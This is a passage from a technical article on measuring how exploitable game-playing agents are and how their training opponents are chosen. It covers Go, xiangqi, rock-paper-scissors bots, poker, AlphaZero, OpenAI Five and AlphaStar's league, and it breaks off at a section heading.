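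Timbers and colleagues found something similar in Go, where they trained two agents by AlphaZero's method, with different ways of learning to evaluate positions. Both agents examined 800 positions by tree search before each move (800 visits). The approximate best response won roughly 20% of games against one agent and 40% against the other. An exact best response would win at least half, since a copy of the frozen agent would win half, so these attempts had found no weakness.

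The researchers then trained the opponent in stages, against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. This raised the results to around 90%, so anyone who had stopped after the first attempts would have wrongly concluded that the agents were hard to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the figures as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero replica, with 800 visits, plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. Their own adversaries, which a later section describes, beat a program that is clearly superhuman.

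The two Go agents also show that the stronger player is not always harder to exploit. One agent beat the other in about 77% of their games, but it lost 40% of its games to the first approximate best response, while the other lost only 20%. Designers who chose between them by head-to-head results alone would have picked the agent whose weakness was easier to find. However, it is uncertain which agent is more exploitable, because the 40% and 20% figures come from before the staged training.

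Li and colleagues compared a standard AlphaZero agent for xiangqi with their own program, JiangJun, which draws its training opponents from a pool according to the pool's Nash equilibrium. They trained approximate best responses to both agents for about 150,000 steps. These won 25.53% of games against AlphaZero and 8.41% against JiangJun, and they conclude that JiangJun is closer to optimal play.

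These win rates measure how hard each program was for a new learner to beat within that budget, and JiangJun was clearly harder. But JiangJun beats the AlphaZero agent in 85% of games, so we would expect a learner with the same training to win less often against JiangJun even if both programs had equally serious weaknesses. The Go results show how much a better training schedule can change such win rates.

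Even an exact exploitability figure doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a policy produced by seven iterations of a standard poker-solving algorithm has an exploitability of 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found the second policy much harder to learn to exploit. An opponent can quickly see how to beat a player who always folds, but might play against the other policy for hours without finding its weakness.

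### Comparing whole populations

In a purely cyclic game, Balduzzi and colleagues argue, the performance of a single agent is meaningless, because it loses to some opponents as much as it wins from others. They propose comparing populations instead. Given populations P and Q, let A be the payoff matrix with P's members as rows and Q's as columns. One player picks from P and the other from Q, and (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium of that game. The relative population performance is the result at equilibrium:

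v(P, Q) = Σ p(i) · A(i, j) · q(j), summed over all members i of P and j of Q

As *NeuPL* (2022) explains, some mixture of population P's members earns at least v(P, Q) against every mixture of population Q's members. In a monotonic game, v(P, Q) compares the best agent in each population.

Suppose P contains rock and paper, and Q contains paper and scissors. If P's owner shows rock with probability x, the average result is −x against paper and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 against scissors. The safest choice makes the two results equal, which gives x = 1/3 and a relative performance of −1/3. If Q contained only rock, P would score +1 by always showing paper. P's score depends on which population it faces, just as an agent's average depends on its opponents.

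The 2021 paper *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* removes this dependence with a related measure, in which one player still chooses a mixture from the population but the opponent may use any policy in the game. The pool of rock and paper scores −1/3, since the worst-case opponent can use scissors. For a population of one agent in a symmetric game, the measure is equivalent to exploitability. It never falls when the population grows, but in a large game it is as hard to calculate as exploitability.

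Li and colleagues tracked relative population performance while JiangJun trained. It rose quickly and then stayed above zero, except at 13,000 and 14,000 steps. They take this pattern as evidence that training had overcome cycles. A positive score means that one population can beat another, but an opponent from neither population might still beat the winner.

Relative population performance also does not measure how much a population can win from weak players. In the disc game, it is zero for any two groups of three agents evenly spaced around the centre, even if one group is much further out and so wins by more.

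### Agents that adapt during a match

All the rock-paper-scissors policies so far choose with the same probabilities in every round. A player with a memory can do better over a long match by working out who the opponent is. If the program draws an opponent from the pool at the start of each match, the best policy begins with the opponent distribution μ as its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. After a sequence of moves h, Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities:

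μ(σ | h) = μ(σ) · P(h | σ) / Σ μ(τ) · P(h | τ), summed over all opponents τ in the pool

P(h | σ) is the probability that opponent σ would have made the moves the agent has seen. The best policy then maximises expected reward over the rest of the match, so it may make some moves just to learn more about the opponent.

Suppose half the opponents show rock 80% of the time and the other half show scissors 80% of the time. Both types show each of their other two hands 10% of the time. In the first round, the agent should expect rock 45% of the time, scissors 45% and paper 10%. It shows rock, which wins 45% of the time and loses 10%, for an average of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If the opponent also shows rock, the chance that it prefers rock rises from a half to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, so the agent switches to paper.

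If only 5% of the pool preferred rock, seeing one rock would raise the chance that the opponent was one of them to only about 30%, and the agent would keep showing rock. It would switch only after seeing a second rock. The opponent distribution therefore affects how the agent opens and how much evidence it needs before it changes its play.

This reasoning can fail against an opponent from outside the pool. In the pool with equal halves, both types show paper 10% of the time, so seeing paper gives the agent no evidence about which type it faces. Against an opponent who always shows paper, the agent still considers the two types equally likely, keeps showing rock and loses every round, even though its play is optimal for the pool it trained on. If 1% of the pool had shown paper 80% of the time, the agent would switch to scissors after two losses.

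A broad pool reduces this risk but cannot remove it in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that after some sequence of moves, the agent does not play each hand with probability 1/3. An opponent can then win on average by playing a best response after that sequence and choosing uniformly at random the rest of the time, which has an expected payoff of 0. Any agent that adapts to its opponent is therefore exploitable.

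Liu, Lanctot and colleagues trained a single neural network to adapt in this way to any distribution over a pool of opponents. The network receives the distribution as an input, so a user can specify the expected opponents before a match. During training, the program draws some opponents from randomly chosen distributions, and the network learns a best response to each distribution. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, where players bid hidden cards for points, the network came close to the exact best response.

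They also tested the method on a game in which players gather rocks, papers and scissors on a map before a confrontation. Players can see only part of the map, so playing well includes scouting the opponent. Treating every opponent in the pool as equally likely worked very well in this game, while the pool's equilibrium mixture could be far from optimal.

### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors bots

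*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both an agent's winnings and its safety from exploitation, using 1,000-round matches and 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. The strongest, Greenberg, uses many methods to predict its opponent's next move, including guessing how the opponent is predicting Greenberg's moves.

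The benchmark gives each player two scores. One is its average reward per match against a bot drawn at random from the benchmark's 43, and the other is its average loss to whichever of those bots does best against it. The second score is a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent outside the 43 might beat the player by more.

| Player | Average reward per match | Loss to the most successful bot |
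|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg** | 288.2 | 3.7 |
| **PopRL** | 258.0 | 11.0 |
| **Iocaine, another competition winner** | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| **PhasenBott** | 232.3 | 111.7 |
| **Chinchilla 70B, a language model** | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| **Best online-learning method** | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| **Equal thirds** | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| **R-NaD** | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |
| **Always rock** | −610.2 | 1000.0 |

PhasenBott has one of the highest averages but loses heavily to another bot. Equal thirds and R-NaD, the regularised method behind DeepNash, are hard to beat but win nothing. Equal thirds has a true exploitability of 0. Its measured exploitability is 9.3 only because the measure takes the largest of 43 noisy averages, which tends to be positive, so PopRL's 11.0 may also be mostly noise.

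Greenberg and Iocaine combine large winnings with small losses, which no player without memory could do. However, their losses are small only against this population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot, the best of them won an average of 420 per match, compared with 316 for the most successful existing bot.

The language model shows that this lower bound can be far below the true value. The researchers gave it the history of the match and asked it to predict the opponent's next hand, then always played the hand that beats the prediction. No bot won more than 45.8 per match from it on average. But its choices are deterministic, so an opponent with a copy of the model could predict every hand and win all 1,000 rounds.

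Lanctot and colleagues also measured how well adaptation carries over to unfamiliar opponents. An agent that used a network with memory and was trained with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method, earned about 220 per match against the bots it had trained on. They then trained agents on 33 bots and tested them on the other 10, repeating this with 50 different choices of the 10. The average fell to between 120 and 130, so what the agents had learned still worked against new bots but earned little more than half as much.

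This is partly because different programmers had built bots with similar habits. A separate network trained on games between 30 bots correctly predicted those bots' moves 69% of the time, and 56% of the time in games between bots it had never seen. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Training the IMPALA agent to identify its opponent as an extra task raised its winnings by roughly 11 to 16 per match.

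PopRL adds a learning opponent, so the agent plays some games against bots and others against a second PopRL agent that trains at the same time and can find its weaknesses. PopRL scored 258 against bots from its own training pool, which can be compared with IMPALA's 220 but not with the 120 to 130 against unfamiliar bots. The best online-learning method needs no training opponents. During each match, it shifts towards whichever simple rules, such as beating the opponent's last hand, would have worked best so far.

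### Exploiting weak players at poker

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to do the same in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Strong poker programs usually treat each hand as a new encounter, although two people may play hundreds of hands against each other. One part of AlphaExploitem's network summarises each earlier hand, another searches for patterns across the summaries, and separate parts process the current hand.

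The agent trained against a league of its highest-rated checkpoints, a buffer of older versions that made a wider variety of mistakes, and a set of hand-written players with common weaknesses. In Leduc poker, for example, the "maniac" tries to raise 95% of the time, and the "folder" folds almost every time it can. The researchers used another set of players only for testing.

The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand, with the agent's record of earlier hands either available or hidden.

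| Game and opponents | Record available | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Leduc, training players** | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| **Leduc, held-out players** | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| **Kuhn, training players** | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **Kuhn, held-out players** | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc poker, the agent won twice as much when it had access to earlier hands, and it did as well against held-out players as against those from training. The difference appears to come from adaptation, not from damage caused by hiding an input the network relies on. An agent trained only in the league and without a memory earned about 0.5, roughly the same as the first agent when earlier hands were hidden.

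The held-out players were often similar to the training players, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar style. One was a "soft maniac" that raised 75% of the time instead of 95%. In Kuhn poker, the held-out set included a player at or near equilibrium. The agent could win little from that player, which may explain part of its lower score there. Only one test opponent, a Kuhn player that alternated between two styles every 50 hands, changed its play during a match. A human who noticed the agent adapting could pretend to be a maniac for a while and then stop.

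Murgoci and colleagues also tested AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker, and it nearly broke even. They take this as a sign that learning to exploit weak players had not made it weaker. But breaking even against an equilibrium player is an easy test, since even someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Measuring how much AlphaExploitem can lose by adapting would require training an opponent to exploit it.

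## Training against current and past selves: AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five both became very strong by playing themselves. AlphaZero trained on board games in which both players see everything, and it played only against its latest version. OpenAI Five trained on the team video game Dota 2, where it could see only part of the map, and it played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself.

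### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero inherited its method from AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A neural network takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player to move. The network's weights start out random.

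Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree, always choosing the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a from position s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. P(s, a) is the network's probability for move a. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through a, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

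When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run nine simulations from a position with three legal moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average evaluation | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.7 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
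| **B** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries B because its one evaluation was better and the search has hardly examined it, even though the network gave A a higher probability. The bonus shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice gradually depends more on the evaluations. The search applies the same rule to the opponent's moves, from the opponent's point of view, so it looks for strong replies as well as strong moves.

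AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then assigned each move a probability π based on how often the search had tried it. If the search tried A 1,200 times, B 300 times and C 100 times, the probabilities were 75%, 19% and 6%. During training, AlphaGo Zero picked its first 30 moves at random with these probabilities and after that always played the most-tried move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search could try any move.

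The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. It stores every position from the game together with π and z. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains, π is available as soon as the search finishes, but z has to wait for the end of the game. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖², summed over moves a

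The first term moves v towards the actual result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The new network guides the next games, and the loop repeats.

The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues found that the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone.

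### What the value output means

The training target for v is the result of a game between two copies of the program, so v estimates how the game will end if both sides play like the current agent. In a game without draws, the probability of winning is (1 + v)/2, so a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance. Chess has draws, so 0.2 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 20% wins and 80% draws.

The original AlphaGo's value network had the same kind of target. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that ideally they would know each position's value under perfect play. In practice, they estimated the value with their strongest policy playing both sides.

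The two values can differ widely. Suppose a player has just made a move that loses to exactly one reply, and the current agent finds that reply in 10% of games. If the player wins the other 90%, the expected result in self-play is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, although the value under perfect play is −1. If the agent learns to find the reply every time, v will fall towards −1. Otherwise, the network will keep learning that the move is good.

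*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests for this error in small games such as Connect Four, where a computer can look up the perfect-play value of each position. It counts positions that the player to move should lose but went on to win in self-play. The paper also describes how errors can spread, because the network learns from games shaped by its earlier mistakes.

"The current agent" is a slight simplification. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the stored games as a queue in which new games replace old ones, so v reflects the play of several recent versions. These versions also played with exploration noise, which the program turns off for serious matches.

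### The best player and the latest player

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in how they choose the version that plays the training games. In AlphaGo Zero, the best player so far generated the games. Training produced a new checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the current best player. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best player. The two methods are easy to confuse, perhaps partly because a figure caption in the AlphaGo Zero paper describes the search as using the latest network. According to the paper's methods section, however, a network had to pass the 55% test before it could generate games.

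AlphaZero has no such test. Silver and colleagues kept a single network, updated it continually and always used its latest weights to generate games.

The 55% threshold was meant to filter out lucky results. A checkpoint as strong as the current best player would win more than 220 of 400 games only about 2% of the time. But the test would not prevent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because a new checkpoint only has to beat the current best player.

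Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero used an opponent pool. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, or about 20 rounds of 25,000, but in each game the player faced only itself. The original AlphaGo did train its policy network against a pool of earlier versions, chosen at random, to keep it from overfitting to the current one.

Dropping the opponent pool seems to have done no harm. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They judged this from Elo ratings, which can hide cycles. A table of match results between checkpoints would have been a better test.

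### Results from 2016 to 2018

AlphaGo Lee, a version of the original AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero's first results, published in December 2017, came from matches of 100 games with one minute per move. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40.

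A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The games were longer, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. It won 91.2% of games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

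AlphaZero had not trained against Stockfish or Elmo, the strongest available programs, so its results against them are good evidence that its skill carried over to strong, unfamiliar opponents. But nobody had designed or trained those programs to find AlphaZero's weaknesses.

Matches from fixed openings test a wider range of positions. In the 2017 evaluation, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times from each of 12 common human openings. It won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24. It won more games than it lost from every opening, though as Black it lost 7 and won 3 in one line of the Sicilian Defence. AlphaZero had already played these openings often in training. The 2018 evaluation included a stronger test, a match using openings from a computer chess championship, many of which favoured one side. AlphaZero won that match convincingly too.

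### Why opponents might not matter in chess and Go

Chess and Go are turn-based games with no element of chance and perfect information, meaning both players see everything. Silver and colleagues explain that every position in such games has an optimal value v*, the result if both sides play perfectly. In principle, a computer can calculate v* by working backwards from the end of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors would also have such a value if the players took turns. The second player would see the first player's hand and always win, so the starting position would be worth −1 to the first player, and neither player would have a reason to randomise.

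One could argue from this that the choice of training opponents should matter little for AlphaZero. A player who always makes a move that preserves v* is sure of at least that result against any opponent, so the right move depends only on the position. Tree search approximates v*, and Silver and colleagues note that its evaluations converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. A program that keeps improving its search should then approach perfect play, which no opponent can beat. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest in their announcement, *AlphaZero*, that the program could master "potentially any perfect information game".

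v* exists, but it doesn't always determine which move to play. Many experts believe that chess is a draw under perfect play. If so, v* is 0 in the starting position, and every move that keeps the draw is equally good by v*, even if it is easy to answer. A program's chance of winning then depends on which mistakes its opponent is likely to make. Suppose one drawing move wins 30% of games against a copy of AlphaZero and another wins 5%. AlphaZero will learn to favor the first because it trains against itself, although the second might work better against a human.

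The convergence of search also assumes unlimited time. With a limited number of simulations, the search may never try a move to which the network assigns a low probability. Suppose the leading move has an average evaluation of 0.5, and the network gives a winning alternative a probability of 0.001. If c is 1 and untried moves start with an average of 0, the alternative's total after 1,600 simulations is 0.001 × √1,600 = 0.04. The search would first try it after about 250,000 simulations. In training, the program adds noise that can help it find such moves, but only at the current position, not further down the tree.

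When the search does reach a new position, it relies on the network's evaluation and can correct it only by searching further. The argument therefore depends on the network being roughly right in the positions that matter, including those that only an unusual opponent would create.

### Whether training covers the positions that matter

Plaat's case for optimism is that a very large number of games covers many positions, and the exploration in tree search should supply enough new ones. Plaat adds that even small problems with overfitting can upset stability.

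AlphaGo Zero's longer training run contained 29 million games. The program stopped any game after 722 moves, so the run included at most about 20 billion positions, a negligible share of those possible in Go. The program's own good moves rule out many of the rest, but it still needs an answer to whatever the opponent plays. In chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn and 40 turns each, an opponent could choose its moves in 35⁴⁰ ways, or about 10⁶². No program can practise against them all, so the network has to generalise.

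Self-play covers only a narrow part of these possibilities because the program's copy rarely makes bad moves and every game starts from the opening position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling also point out that AlphaZero chooses moves at random only in the early part of the game. They compared the positions that AlphaZero and their Go-Exploit method visited, and confirmed that AlphaZero did less exploration later in the game.

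In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) tested coverage directly in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. They trained AlphaZero and had it play 1,000 games against a perfect opponent with each of five random seeds. It quickly learned to draw every game, which is the best possible result against such an opponent. They then compared the network's value estimate for every legal position with the true value.

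Many of the network's value estimates were badly wrong. In some positions the squared error was above 3.5, out of a maximum of 4, so the network predicted an almost certain loss for the winning side. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. Sometimes the network gave a high probability to a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. This contradiction is possible because the training formula scores the two outputs separately.

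Search hid these errors because it can correct a wrong value by looking further ahead. In tic-tac-toe it can look all the way to the end of the game, but in Go it can't, so an error in an unfamiliar position may survive the search. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such errors may explain why amateurs can beat strong Go programs with certain strategies, described in a later section. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and many of the badly judged positions would never arise against a good player. It does show that an agent can get perfect results against a perfect opponent and still badly misjudge other positions.

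Search can prevent training from correcting an error. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess. The network evaluated a position at 0.004, almost exactly even, but a search showed that it was losing, with a value of −0.82. Ordinary search therefore avoided the position, so it didn't appear in the training games and the network never learned its true value. If the position came up at the edge of a later search, the program would again treat it as even. The paper proposes a modified search that steers training games into positions the network misjudges, so that the next round of training can correct those errors.

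The choice of opponents matters less in chess and Go than in rock-paper-scissors, because a perfect strategy exists that needs no randomness and no knowledge of the opponent. But AlphaZero's finite training doesn't reach that strategy, so its opponents still determine which of its errors training exposes.

### OpenAI Five's opponents

The argument from perfect information doesn't apply to Dota 2, because all the players act at once and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained its program for this game over ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019.

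OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. Each copy chose about 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game. The system used no tree search, so it couldn't correct a bad policy by looking ahead during a game.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Berner and colleagues included past versions to avoid what they call strategy collapse. An agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor may need just a few strategies, and can forget how to play against a wider variety of opponents.

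The program didn't choose evenly among past versions. Each one had a quality score q, and the program drew version i with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ e^(q_j), summed over all past versions j

Every ten iterations of training, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the learner beat version i, that version's score changed to

q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i)

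where N is the number of past versions. When the learner lost, the score stayed the same.

Dividing by p_i corrects for how often the learner meets each version. In each game against a past opponent, the program draws version i with probability p_i. If the learner beats that version with probability w_i, the expected fall in version i's score is p_i · w_i · 0.01/(N · p_i), or 0.01 · w_i/N, which varies between versions only with the learner's chance of winning.

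Suppose the pool has 100 past versions, and two of them start with equal scores. The learner always beats the first and beats the second in half of their games. After 100,000 games against the pool, the first version's score has fallen by about 10 and the second's by about 5. The program is then about 150 (e⁵) times as likely to choose the second, harder opponent as the first.

This rule concentrates practice on versions the learner still struggles to beat, but it reacts slowly to forgetting. Because scores never rise, an old version that the learner has forgotten how to beat becomes a more frequent opponent only as the other scores fall.

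The procedure resembles fictitious play, as Berner and colleagues note, but it uses the latest policy instead of the average one and gives past versions much less weight. A change that gains one percentage point against the latest version counts as an improvement unless it loses more than four points, on average, against past opponents.

### OpenAI Five's reward

Berner and colleagues wanted a policy that was as likely as possible to beat professional players, but they trained it to maximise a different quantity, which they designed at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game.

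| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| **Winning the game** | +5 |
| **Destroying a barracks** | +6 |
| **Destroying a third-tier tower** | +4.5 |
| **Own hero's death** | −1 |
| **Each unit of gold gained** | +0.006 |
| **Each unit of experience gained** | +0.002 |

OpenAI made these rewards zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of the game that had passed. Without this scaling, the later stages would have dominated training, because heroes grow stronger and earn more rewards as the game proceeds.

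Each hero's final reward was a mix of its own reward and the team's average, weighted by a setting called team spirit. At 0, a hero received only its own reward, and at 1, all five shared equally. Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training, because individual rewards made basic skills easier to learn and shared rewards matched the real aim of the game.

Discounting gave the extra rewards more weight, relative to winning, than the table shows. By late in training, the horizon for discounting future rewards had grown to 14 minutes, so a win 45 minutes away counted for only about 4% as much as an immediate one, or 0.2 points. With the three-minute horizon used in many of the experiments, it counted for almost nothing. At the start of a game, the program was therefore learning mainly from gold, experience and buildings.

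While investigating a fault, a member of the team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero and found by accident that the altered program won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it raised the chance of winning without raising the reward.

OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for winning and losing. Skill was measured with TrueSkill, a rating system like Elo, scaled so that a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. The agent learned much more slowly than one trained with the full reward, but it reached a rating of 155, while a hand-written program was rated roughly 100. So the extra rewards weren't necessary for learning to play reasonably well, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would eventually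 have matched OpenAI Five.

### Randomised conditions

Berner and colleagues also varied the training games so that the program would encounter more of the situations that human opponents might create. They drew each team's heroes at random from a pool of 17 and varied the heroes' starting money, speed, strength and other attributes. Fixed rules determined which items to buy, but the researchers randomly changed these purchases during training.

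Some of the changes helped the program discover strategies. Roshan, a neutral monster, is too strong for beginners, so an agent that has lost to it a few times may learn never to go near it. The researchers randomised Roshan's health so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

At one stage, the agents also learned to move as a group of five and fight anyone they met. This brought quick rewards but left the resources elsewhere on the map to the other team. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to particular areas and penalising them for leaving. In a later experiment, these assignments made little difference.

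With these pieces in place, the effective objective is

0.8 · R(π, latest version) + 0.2 · Σ p_i · R(π, past version i) + a bonus for unpredictability

R is a team's average discounted reward for fights, resources, buildings and victory, minus the other team's, in games with randomised heroes, items and starting conditions. The program learned to outscore its latest version by as much as possible and, to a lesser extent, the past versions it still had trouble beating. This objective includes no human opponents, although the goal was to beat professionals.

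### What OpenAI Five's results show

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match 2–0 against OG, the reigning world champions, becoming the first program to beat world champions at an esport. Two games are weak evidence about the program's chance of winning, since a team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time. The match also allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items.

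The earlier matches strengthen the case. OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, in August 2018, and later that month lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. From October on, it won all 12 of its recorded games against four professional teams, including the two against OG. If it had an even chance in each game, it would win all 12 about once in 4,000 attempts. The program kept changing during this period, so the games don't measure the final version exactly, but together they make luck an unlikely explanation. They show that strength gained in self-play carried over to skilled humans who played the game normally, though none of the teams had months to study the final version.

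OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, partly to see whether people could consistently exploit it with creative or unusual play. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. However, 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human team abandoned. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as both teams had chosen their heroes. In the games that people finished, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

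The abandoned games therefore make little difference to the win rate, but they reduce the amount of testing. Teams played only 2.3 games on average, and many of those ended early, so most teams had little chance to find a weakness and practise exploiting it.

The 99.4% win rate measures average strength against the people who chose to play, not exploitability, so it can also hide a successful exploit. If one team had found a strategy that won ten games in a row, those losses would have lowered the overall win rate by only 0.14 percentage points. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. We would need each team's full record and a description of how it won to tell whether any of them had found a reliable method.

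The strongest evidence on exploitability came from OpenAI's retraining. After the public games, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. OpenAI Five had trained through many changes to its network and to the game's rules, while Rerun used the final versions of both throughout. Rerun trained for two months, used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

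If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, Rerun averaged at least 0.96 per game against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.96 out of a possible 1, even though it had beaten the world champions and almost every public team. Rerun had trained against its own current and past versions, not specifically to beat OpenAI Five, so it may have been a much stronger player in general. This one pairing can't show whether OpenAI Five also had particular weaknesses that a weaker player could exploit.

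The result also does not show that Rerun was hard to exploit, because it tested Rerun against only one opponent, OpenAI Five, which was produced by nearly the same training method. OpenAI's automatic ratings had a similar limitation, since most of the 83 reference agents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five. To save time, the rating program also avoided opponents rated more than ten points above or below the agent it was testing. If a new version had forgotten how to beat a much older and weaker one, the ratings would probably not have shown it.

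## Training against opponents built to find weaknesses: AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, practised against many opponents trained specifically to beat it. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had no such opponents in training because they practised only against their own current and past versions.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg). Players can see enemy units only near their own, so good players send out scouts. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a ten-minute game takes thousands of actions.

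The game has many cycles, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019) reports that even fictitious self-play, which trains against all past versions, did not produce strong agents. The learner concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve and neglects the rest, which then look worse than they are. DeepMind's solution copies the way a human player who wants to improve may ask a friend to practise one particular attack against them. The friend is only trying to expose a flaw, not to become good at the whole game.

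### The league

DeepMind calls its opponent pool a league. Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each race, and the program regularly added frozen copies of them to the league as "players". After 44 days the league had almost 900 players. All twelve agents started from networks that imitated human games. Resetting an agent returns it to that starting point.

| Agent type | Number | Opponents | Program saves a copy | Program resets the agent |
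|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten versions and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **Main exploiter** | 3 | Current main agents | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| **League exploiter** | 6 | All past players | After it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of saves, at random |

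At about 50,000 steps per second, two billion steps took roughly 11 hours. "Forgotten versions" are past main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten versions or strong past exploiters, the 15% goes to games between current main agents, which brings those games to half of the total.

A main exploiter that has just been reset plays like a decent human amateur and may lose nearly every game against the main agents. If it wins less than 20% of the time, it also practises against their earlier versions, which are easier to beat. Once it finds a weakness or runs out of time, the program saves a copy and resets the exploiter, which may then find a different weakness. The copy stays in the league, so the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it.

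No main exploiter targets the league exploiters, which are meant to find strategies that no player in the league can handle. These strategies may have serious weaknesses of their own.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

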